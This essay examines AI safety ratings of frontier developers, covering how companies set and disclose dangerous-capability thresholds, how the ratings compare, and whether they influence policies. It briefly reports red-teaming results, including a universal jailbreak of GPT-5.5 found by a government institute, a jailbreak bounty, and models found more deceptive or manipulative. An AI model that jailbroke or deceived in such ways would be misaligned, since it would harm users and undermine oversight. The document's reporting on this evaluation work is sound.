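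In the winter edition, the institute published a domain score only if at least three reviewers had graded the domain. Its Summer 2026 description of the method does not mention this condition. The institute also stopped printing domain scores to two decimal places, so readers can no longer tell whether the three C+ grades for Risk Assessment were nearly identical or almost 0.4 points apart.

The panel changes between editions. It had seven members in 2024, six in Summer 2025, eight that winter and seven in Summer 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after the winter edition, and Trager joined. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Russell served on all three of the most recent panels. But since members grade only some domains, the people who grade Safety Frameworks could change more than the membership list suggests. The institute hopes that stable indicators and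 absolute scales will keep editions comparable. They help, but the falls in Risk Assessment suggest that a half-letter change in a grade does not prove that the company has changed.

Companies have more reason to object to the institute's politics. Its president, Max Tegmark, used the Summer 2025 results to argue that self-regulation had failed and that only legally binding safety standards would work. The institute says it wants the Index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Because it campaigns for regulation, the institute has an interest in showing that voluntary efforts are poor, and it chooses the companies, defines the indicators and assembles the evidence.

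Some panel members have also taken public positions. Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the grades.

Two indicators in Information Sharing measure how companies respond to the institute itself, which makes its role awkward. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. With equal weights, the two together would be worth up to 0.13 points of the overall score, not much less than the 0.17 for Risk Analysis and Evaluation. A company can have sound tests and clear thresholds while disagreeing with the institute about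 a ban, so the endorsement should not affect its safety grade.

The institute has taken some sensible precautions. Its staff do not grade, and it says it chose expert reviewers without conflicts of interest. It also publishes the grading sheets, so companies can point to entries they consider wrong. A harsh panel would probably still lower everyone's grades, and this would affect a claim that the whole industry is failing more than a comparison of two companies.

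This objection applies less to the finding about thresholds than to the grades, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a test score. The STREAM graders and Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in system cards without relying on the institute. SaferAI reached the same conclusion about frameworks, but this is weaker confirmation because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

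The Index also depends on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. That assumption is the bigger weakness for thresholds, because a company could set a threshold after seeing the results and claim to have set it beforehand, and the panel would have to believe it.

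## What the 2026 Index recorded about nine companies' test conclusions

The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a grading sheet on nine models, one from each company, for the Risk Assessment domain of its Summer 2026 Index. The sheet covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. For each danger, the institute's staff recorded what the company had concluded about its model ("Safety Framework Decision") and why ("Rationale"). Comparing these entries with the companies' own documents shows which conclusions are based on a published number.

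The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the companies have released newer models since. The sheet was already slightly out of date at the cutoff, because the institute graded Claude Opus 4.7 even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had come out six days earlier. The entries are a useful record of how companies argued in the first half of 2026, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

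The table lists the main conclusions. Each company's grade covers the whole domain, so it is the same in all of that company's rows.

| Model and danger | Test-level criterion stated? | Value published? | Company's conclusion | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), biology | Yes, for some tests | Yes: 30%, 50% and 80% | High capability, so safeguards apply | C+ |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | Not explicitly | No | High, but below Critical | C+ |
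| GPT-5.5, AI research | No | No | Below High | C+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), all five dangers | Yes, alert thresholds | No | Above the alert threshold for cyberattacks only, and below every capability threshold | C+ |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), biology | None recorded | No | Unsure about known weapons, so safeguards apply; below the threshold for novel ones | C+ |
| Claude Opus 4.7, AI research | Yes, for a trend across models | Yes: a doubling of speed | Below the threshold | C+ |
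| Muse Spark (Meta), biology | None recorded | No | Danger not ruled out; acceptable with safeguards | D+ |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | None recorded | No | No risk tier assigned | D- |
| V4 (DeepSeek), GLM-5 (Z.ai), Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud), Mistral Large 3 | None recorded | No | None recorded | F |

### Biology thresholds that readers can check

According to the sheet, GPT-5.5 "falls under pre-determined quantitative thresholds" on the biology tests most relevant to Critical, OpenAI's higher capability threshold. The numbers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) support only a weaker claim.

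OpenAI describes only one of these thresholds as pre-determined. It set an alert threshold under which a 30% jump over GPT-5.4 on a set of biochemistry questions would warrant further investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, 1.35 points above GPT-5.4's 30.97%. OpenAI says the questions test general knowledge that correlates with biological risk but doesn't directly contribute to it.

The threshold also has a weakness, because it compares each model only with the one before, so a series of models could go from 31% to 60% to 89% in two releases without a 30-point jump. OpenAI appears to count percentage points, which means GPT-5.5 would have needed about 61% to trigger an investigation. If OpenAI had meant a relative increase, a score of about 40.3% would have been enough. GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computing power per answer, scored 39.26%.

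Two other numbers apply to tests of biological design. In one test, the model must identify the one protein out of five candidates that binds to a given target, using predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI proposes 50% as the threshold for concern. It reasons that errors compound over the steps of a laboratory project, so a dangerous project becomes realistic only when each step usually works. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of working, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance. This is a good argument for a fairly high threshold, but not for choosing 50% over 60% or 70%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 had minimal ability at the task.

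In the other test, the model designs DNA sequences that attract proteins that switch genes on or off. OpenAI set the threshold at beating Ledidi, a freely available design method, 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 fell well short. OpenAI does not explain why it chose 80%. A model that won 70% of the time would miss the threshold but still beat the free method in most cases.

OpenAI doesn't say when it chose either number, or that a result below both would rule out Critical. It says only that it is treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. It never calls the model "below Critical" there, though it uses that phrase for cyberattacks. The institute's staff seem to have concluded themselves that the model is below Critical in biology. Their reading is plausible, since OpenAI uses its biology tests as indicators for both High and Critical, and its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* explicitly places a biology model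 trained from GPT-5.5 below Critical.

Even so, OpenAI had improved considerably on its o3 report, which did not specify any result that would have changed the company's conclusion. A biologist who thinks 50% is too lenient can now propose another number.

### AI research: one company states a number and the other does not

OpenAI disclosed less about its tests of AI research ability in the same system card. Its High threshold is ability equal to that of a capable mid-career research engineer, and OpenAI says its four tests "indicate we can rule this out". It doesn't say what score on any of them would have stopped it from ruling this out.

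One of the tests uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 5.8%, which looks reassuring. Another test consists mainly of 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score of 50.5% is much harder to interpret, because a mid-career engineer might do better or worse. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 did not significantly improve on GPT-5.4, but this helps only if readers already accept that GPT-5.4 was below the threshold.

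For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the institute recorded no test-level threshold for the biology evaluations but did record a numerical one for AI research. Anthropic tracks its models' abilities over time with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the AI research threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the speed of improvement. For example, if its models had been gaining 10 points a year on the index and then began gaining 17, the ratio would be 1.7, below the limit of 2.

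A trend like this reveals danger late. Opus 4.7's score reflects the help earlier models gave in building it, and its own contribution to research will show up only in its successors' scores. By the time a doubling has lasted long enough to count as sustained, Anthropic may have been using the models that caused it for months. The trend can therefore show that research has sped up, but it is weak evidence that a new model will not speed it up further.

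Anthropic's other reason was the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer based this on talking to employees and observing their work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them for the decision, so a rule-out score for those tests would not have changed it. Anthropic was candid about this, but an outsider can't repeat the officer's observations, and METR had already found Anthropic's argument about the same risk inadequate for the previous model, Opus 4.6.

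### Thresholds that only Google DeepMind can see

For each danger, the sheet places Gemini 3.1 Pro above or below an alert threshold, but Google DeepMind's own documents don't give the thresholds. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for much of its safety information. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that the new card offered only a quick summary of the framework tests.

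Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model, is more detailed but also gives no values for the alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and exceeded the alert threshold. Readers can infer little beyond the fact that the threshold is no higher than 11.

Readers have to guess even more about the manipulation study. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people and measured their beliefs before and after they either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with arguments on a topic. The company told some of the chatbots to persuade people and gave them manipulative techniques to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the odds of a change in belief by a factor of up to 3.6 compared with the flashcards, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind says this is below the alert threshold.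 Readers can't tell whether that threshold is a factor of 4 or 10, though the company may have good reasons for tolerating 3.6.

Outsiders also can't tell how far a threshold has moved if it was never published. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for biological and other weapons. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had reached the capability threshold too, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The company then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, the set of biology research questions, and about the same on the virology test.

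The new method may well be better, but outsiders can't tell a sincere correction from a convenient one. Publishing the old and new values would help them judge, but it wouldn't be enough, because Google DeepMind makes the final decision on weapons through a "holistic, expert-led" process in which no single score is decisive.

### Failing at the dangerous task itself

A company needs a numerical threshold less when its test closely resembles the danger. To rule out Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, with a large computing budget and campaigns that lasted days. The model found promising leads but did not produce a working attack of critical severity on any target. Google DeepMind similarly tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and the model solved none.

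Zero successes are much easier to interpret than a score of 50%. These tests still have no stated criterion for ruling out a capability, which will matter as soon as a model succeeds once. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that a single working attack was not enough to meet it. Other results were already less reassuring. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

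A score of zero is also limited evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the score depends on how well the testers elicited that ability. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 kept improving as it received more computing power, up to the limit of the test. OpenAI acknowledges that its own results are a lower bound on what the model can do.

The conclusion soon stopped being true of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* again reported that the new models were below Critical, but in September the company concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

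### Applying safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it is hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 can help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the stricter level it had introduced with Claude Opus 4. It now treats a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help people make these weapons.

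Meta reached a similar position in a different way. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines thresholds in words, by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta could not rule out such a contribution from Muse Spark without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model as high risk. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower" and released the model. When Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability threshold, it gives the model a formal label and treats it as if it had reached the threshold.

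This approach reduces the need for a rule-out criterion because the company no longer uses the test to decide whether to apply safeguards. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model could help someone build a weapon, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past its safeguards. The attacker then has a 3% chance of getting real help. If the model certainly has the ability, that chance rises only to 5%. If the model's chance of having the ability stays at 60% but the safeguards fail half the time, the attacker's chance rises to 30%. A company in this position learns more from testing its safeguards than from testing the model's biology knowledge again.

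The company then needs to say how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and what result would make it delay a release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI answers only the first part. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The institute's experts developed it in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

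OpenAI released the model without saying how many hours of resistance would have been enough. It reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This mostly shows that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, while an attacker will look for new ones.

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology test questions. This is close to a threshold for safeguards because it specifies exactly what counts as a failure. But the contest began when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the company promised only to learn from any successful attack and fix the problem quickly. Participants also had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders might never hear of a success.

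There is less evidence on Meta. The institute's staff noted that Meta had hired outside firms to test Muse Spark's resistance to jailbreaks and harmful requests, but they did not record a failure rate at which the remaining risk would have risen above moderate.

Precautions cannot always replace showing that a model is not dangerous. Filters and account bans restrict outside users, but they do much less when the danger comes from a company using its own model to automate research. Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI asked security experts where its cyber protections might hinder legitimate defensive work. With a credible criterion for ruling out danger, a company could justify relaxing the restrictions on a weaker model.

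The company also has to show that its model is below the next threshold, where its existing safeguards may not be enough. Anthropic's next threshold is the ability to help produce novel biological or chemical weapons. Eleven experts tested Opus 4.7 and found it good at combining published work but weak on new approaches and too confident that its methods would succeed. It also did worse than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, on two biological design tasks. The institute's staff recorded no result that would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's method seems to have stayed much the same, since *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights that Anthropic's assessment of a later model depended on human-intensive evaluations.

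### Scores without a conclusion

xAI published test results for Grok 4.1 but did not assign it a risk tier. According to the sheet, the model performed about as well as Grok 4 on biology and chemistry, and well below human professionals on cybersecurity. It was also more deceptive and manipulative. The sheet lists no tests of AI research. xAI's framework does set a limit on dishonesty on MASK, one of the benchmarks in the system card, but the staff wrote that xAI had assigned no formal threshold. A reviewer would have needed the framework to find it.

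Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk from Opus 4.7. Z.ai presented the score as an achievement, and the Future of Life Institute noted that it was not part of a risk assessment. Z.ai apparently ran some safety tests, because the sheet states that it released the same version it tested, but there are no details about the tests.

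The sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral under all five dangers. With Z.ai's five entries, that makes 20 with no conclusion about whether a model is dangerous. An F seems fair for so little published evidence, even if some of these companies test more than they disclose.

### What the C+ registered

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, and in explaining the grades the institute said little about how the companies reached their conclusions. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for AI research and scheming. Google DeepMind was slightly behind because its model cards were less detailed. The institute ranked OpenAI first in the domain for its range of tests and its work with outside testers.

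The written grading scale gave reviewers similar guidance and does not mention thresholds at any grade. It describes a C as "partial assessments" with uneven validity or elicitation and little external input, and a B as robust assessments with limited external review. The description of every grade also covers how well the company controls serious harm, so reviewers could give credit for safeguards.

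The sheet also made it hard to see that readers can check OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's. It mentions OpenAI's "pre-determined quantitative thresholds" but leaves out their values of 30%, 50% and 80%. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below most of its alert thresholds but does not mention that their values are secret. The two entries therefore look much alike, and reviewers would have had to open the original documents to find the difference.

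Equal grades might still be reasonable, because a reviewer who cared only about rule-out criteria would have had trouble ranking the three companies. OpenAI published thresholds for biology but none for AI research, Anthropic appears to have published them for AI research but not for biology, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for everything but keeps them private.

Meta's D+ is harder to explain from the published comments. Meta's conclusion about biology was at least as cautious as Anthropic's. The institute notes that Meta ran no manipulation tests, but the sheet shows the same gap for OpenAI, which two reviewers praised for its breadth.

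## Which developers scored worst and how far the ratings agree

The raters graded different companies, so last place depends partly on which companies were included. AI Lab Watch covered seven companies in July 2025, and TIME reported SaferAI's scores for five that month. SaferAI's later study covered twelve (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the twelve-company column below may be out of date.

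The table ranks companies by overall score. An equals sign marks a tie, and a dash means that the rater left the company out.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, twelve-company study | AI Safety Index, Summer 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
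| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5= | 5 | 8= | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | – | – | 7 | 8 |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5= | – | 6= | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | 9 |
| G42 | – | – | 3 | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | 6= | – | – |
| NVIDIA | – | – | 8= | – | – |
| Magic | – | – | 10 | – | – |
| Naver | – | – | 11 | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | 12 | – | – |

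### Lowest overall

DeepSeek has the worst overall record. It came last in both 2025 ratings that included it, and in the Summer 2026 Index only Mistral, which was new to the Index, scored lower. Cohere came last in SaferAI's study, but neither of the other raters graded it. SaferAI did not score DeepSeek or Mistral because they had no framework.

Only five companies appear in all five columns. Of these, xAI scored lowest in every column except the Summer 2025 Index, where Meta scored 0.17 points lower.

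The Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that its method may lower the scores of Chinese companies, because the Index rewards voluntary self-governance and public disclosure, whereas China relies more on regulation. Public AI services in China must pass a government-supervised security assessment. But the draft standard that companies used to prepare for it listed 29 risks and no longer mentioned the severe dangers of the most advanced models. Passing the assessment would therefore not show that DeepSeek had tested for those dangers.

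### Lowest on thresholds in frameworks

METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The same three companies have the lowest combined marks for thresholds in SaferAI's study of twelve companies. Cohere scored the lowest of the three on risk analysis as a whole, with 5%.

Companies without a framework have committed to even less. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

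Among the five companies that every rater covered, Meta scored lowest on numerical thresholds. It got 0% in both the twelve-company study and SaferAI's June 2025 scores, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced. xAI's draft framework got the highest mark in June, 75%, but its final framework got 10%.

Stricter grading probably explains part of that fall. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both times, but the mark dropped from 50% to 25% after SaferAI changed the criterion from thresholds for "most risks" to thresholds for "all risks".

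### Lowest on reported testing

Some companies published test results but did not state a criterion for them, although they could have. Others published no tests, so they had no results to set a criterion for. The next table separates these cases for mid-2025. Its page counts come from the Future of Life Institute and cover only severe risks. The Anthropic and OpenAI reports each describe two models.

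| Company and model | What it published about dangerous abilities | Pages | AI Lab Watch risk assessment | Index Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Results, with thresholds for many tests | 36 | 44% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Results without a criterion | 16 | 32% | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Results without a criterion | 8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | A statement that it had run tests, but no results | 1 | 1% | 1.0 |
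| Z.ai, GLM-4 | Nothing | 0 | – | 0.35 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Nothing | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

DeepSeek and xAI were the worst on reported testing in mid-2025. By Summer 2026 xAI had published results and risen to a D-, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all got an F.

Neither rating has a separate score for leaving out criteria. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples of that omission in the table, yet they came second and third for testing on both scales. This seems fair, because outsiders can at least dispute a published score. But readers can't use the bottom of either ranking to identify which companies failed to say what would count as safe.

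### How closely two of the ratings match

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published their ratings on the same day in July 2025, and five companies appear in both. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The calculation starts by squaring the difference between each company's two ranks and adding up the squares.

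| Company | SaferAI place | Index place overall | Difference squared | Index place, Safety Frameworks | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4= | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4= | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4= | 1 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

For n companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five companies and a sum of 6, that is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

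The Index's Safety Frameworks scores are closer in subject to SaferAI's ratings. The panel gave Anthropic 2.15, OpenAI 2.0 and the other three companies 1.5 each. The three tied companies are each ranked 4, the average of third, fourth and fifth place. The formula then gives 0.9, or 0.89 after the usual correction for ties.

Both figures are weak evidence of agreement because they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those match SaferAI's order at least as well as the Index did, so a random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The 0.89 means only that SaferAI put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, as the panel did, which a random order would do one time in 20.

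Those two companies account for all the agreement. For Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, the correlation with the overall Index is −0.5. The correlation for all five is also sensitive to small changes in score. It would have been 0.9 if Meta had scored just above xAI in the Index instead of 0.17 points below.

AI Lab Watch's ranking of the same five companies has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.8 with the Index's. The later editions of SaferAI and the Index have a higher correlation with each other, 0.9, because they differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by a single point. However, SaferAI graded an older version of Anthropic's policy than the panel did in 2026.

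### Why Meta's place differs so much

SaferAI put Meta third of the five developers in July 2025, and the Index put it last. SaferAI counts only written commitments. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME that Google had made few solid commitments despite doing good safety research. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account.

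Meta had the highest mark of the five developers for risk analysis in SaferAI's June 2025 scores, 36%, despite getting 0% for numerical thresholds. It scored 90% for describing the outcomes it would not accept and 90% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short.

SaferAI's ranking depends heavily on how its four dimensions are weighted. Meta has the highest average on risk identification and risk analysis (34.5%), ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the lowest on risk treatment and governance (17%), behind xAI (20.5%) and Google DeepMind (19.5%).

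At least one Index reviewer gave more weight to treatment and governance, arguing that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". This helps explain why the panel gave Meta's framework no more credit than Google DeepMind's or xAI's.

The rest of Meta's fall came from subjects that SaferAI does not grade. Google DeepMind finished 0.70 points above Meta in the Index, and nearly half of that gap came from Information Sharing. xAI finished above Meta because it was 1.3 points ahead in Information Sharing and a full point ahead in Governance and Accountability. Reviewers credited xAI for revealing the standing instructions it gives its models, for answering the institute's survey and for Elon Musk's support of a California safety bill. But Meta was a full point ahead of xAI in Risk Assessment, so the overall order of these two companies is a poor guide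 to how they compare on dangerous capability evaluations.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

In June 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave the Index's reviewers SaferAI's overall scores, its scores on each criterion and the quotations behind them. The reviewers then had about two weeks to grade. They were free to disagree, but the 0.89 for frameworks partly compares SaferAI's scores with grades from people who had just read those scores. The institute was still using SaferAI's indicators and evidence in 2026.

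This borrowing cannot explain all of the agreement. The average of the five domains other than Safety Frameworks still puts the companies in the same order, and its correlation with SaferAI is still 0.7. The reviewers may have let their impression of one domain affect their grades in another, but most of the evidence in those five domains did not come from SaferAI.

The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's tracker of companies' safety research as evidence for Existential Safety. Boosting safety research makes up 14% of AI Lab Watch's own score, so the same papers can raise a company's score in both ratings. Stein-Perlman had not updated the tracker since September 2025, and for the Summer 2026 edition the Future of Life Institute added newer research and more companies. SaferAI has also drawn on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues cite it for their observation that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds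 in xAI's draft framework.

All three raters also depend mainly on what companies publish. If a company misreported a test, all three could repeat the mistake, and their agreement would make it look more credible. The ratings are more useful for checking how each rater read a document than as independent evidence of how safe a company is.

### Whether disclosure is punished

On the Index's Risk Assessment grade, a company cannot score lower by publishing a weak test than by publishing nothing. The lowest grade, an F worth zero, goes to companies with "no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities". In Summer 2025 Meta, which said only that it had tested Llama 4, scored higher than xAI, which said nothing about testing. In AI Lab Watch both companies got 1%, so Meta's statement neither helped nor hurt it.

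xAI's overall place in Summer 2026 looks like a counterexample. It had published tests and a framework with numbers, yet it finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework and had drawn no conclusions about dangerous abilities. But xAI was ahead of both companies in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. It fell behind mainly in Current Harms, with an F against their C-, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. That difference alone cost xAI at least 0.17 points of its overall score, most of the 0.23 by which it trailed Z.ai. Withholding its test results would have lowered its score further.

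A company that reports bad results cannot be sure whether reviewers will criticize or praise it. In discussing xAI's testing, the Future of Life Institute mentioned the model's "concerning propensities", some of which xAI had reported itself. But reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave.

SaferAI gives companies a stronger reason not to publish a framework, because it leaves those without one out of its rating. Cohere published a weak framework and came last with 8%, while Mistral broke its promise to publish one and got no score. SaferAI had rated Mistral "very weak" in 2024 but has since switched to grading only frameworks, so Mistral avoided another bad rating.

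SaferAI could fix this by giving 0% to every company that promised a framework but did not publish one. Cohere would then rank twelfth of eighteen, ahead of the six companies that broke the promise.

A company that already has a framework loses little in SaferAI's rating by removing a numerical threshold from it. xAI lost about 1.4 points from its total when its mark for numerical thresholds fell from 75% to 10%. Over the same period, it gained about 4 points as its mark for identifying risks rose from 5% to 22%. xAI could therefore more than make up for the lost thresholds by describing in more detail how an attack might unfold.

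## Whether the grades changed what developers do

A developer may improve its framework after a bad grade without having paid attention to the grade. A change is good evidence that a rating influenced the developer if the change fixes something the rater had specifically criticised and has no better explanation. The evidence is stronger if the developer credits the rating.

Few changes could meet all four conditions, because a company gains little by admitting that a poor grade embarrassed it. When a company gives no reason for a change, comparing it with other companies can help show whether the grade was the cause. If a rater criticises three companies for an omission and only those three soon correct it, the rating is a likely cause, but if ungraded companies make the same correction at the same time, something else probably prompted it.

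### The record since 2024

Timing alone is weak evidence that a rating prompted a revision, because the raters published so often. In 2025 they released new grades or reviews in May, June, July, October and December, so almost any revision that year came within a few months of a rating.

| Date | Ratings and reviews | Developers | Laws and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | AI Lab Watch launches | | Companies promise safety frameworks at the Seoul summit |
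| October 2024 | SaferAI's first ratings | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | |
| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index | | |
| February 2025 | | Meta's framework and xAI's draft | Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul promises |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework | |
| May–June 2025 | New AI Lab Watch scorecard; review of evaluation reports | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | |
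| July–August 2025 | SaferAI's new ratings; second Index; STREAM | xAI's final framework | EU code of practice |
| September–October 2025 | STREAM comparison of three system cards | | California passes SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Third Index | | |
| January–February 2026 | | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | SB 53 takes effect |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | |
| July 2026 | Fourth Index; SaferAI's update | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4; OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
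| August–September 2026 | | OpenAI pauses some training and finds that Astra has reached Critical | |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI's account of how it manages risk from training to release | |

The timing of some policies makes it unlikely that the grades influenced them. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, seven months before AI Lab Watch launched. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, the same month as SaferAI's first ratings and three weeks after Stein-Perlman criticised the company's thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. If the process was similar in 2024, work on Version 2.0 was probably well under way before the ratings or the criticism appeared.

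### New frameworks in 2025

Meta and xAI had no finished framework when SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute first graded them in late 2024, and both scored poorly. By the end of February 2025, Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft. The timing is consistent with the ratings having influenced both companies, and publishing a framework addresses the criticism that a company lacked one.

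But both companies had already promised frameworks in Seoul in May 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings, and the frameworks were due at the Paris summit in February 2025. The promise included thresholds for the level of severe risk the companies would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards.

Other companies' behaviour also suggests that the Seoul commitments prompted companies to publish frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Naver published theirs although neither SaferAI nor the institute had graded them in 2024. SaferAI had rated Mistral "very weak", and the institute had given Z.ai an F for safety frameworks, yet both companies broke their promise to publish one. The bad grades may still have made Meta and xAI keener to meet the deadline.

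xAI's final framework is a better test, because it came out six months after the Paris deadline and only a month after both raters had graded the company again. xAI had improved its account of how it identifies risks, and SaferAI raised its mark for that. But xAI had also dropped the capability thresholds in its draft. If xAI was trying to please the raters, it did not try on this point.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, four months after the first Index gave it a D- for the old one. In a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had said that the update would incorporate what it had learned over the past year. When it published the new version, OpenAI thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers", a description that could include raters but is too broad to credit them. Stein-Perlman called the new framework "clearly better but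 underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for risks from misaligned models. It still described its thresholds in words, so it did not fix the omission that raters continued to criticise.

### How companies have answered the raters

The clearest sign that companies pay attention to the Index is that some answer its survey, though no law requires it. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, writing that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". This must mean that five had never taken part in the same edition before, because xAI had answered earlier surveys. Five companies also answered in Summer 2026, but Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out. According to the Institute, this was the first time xAI had failed to respond since the Index began.

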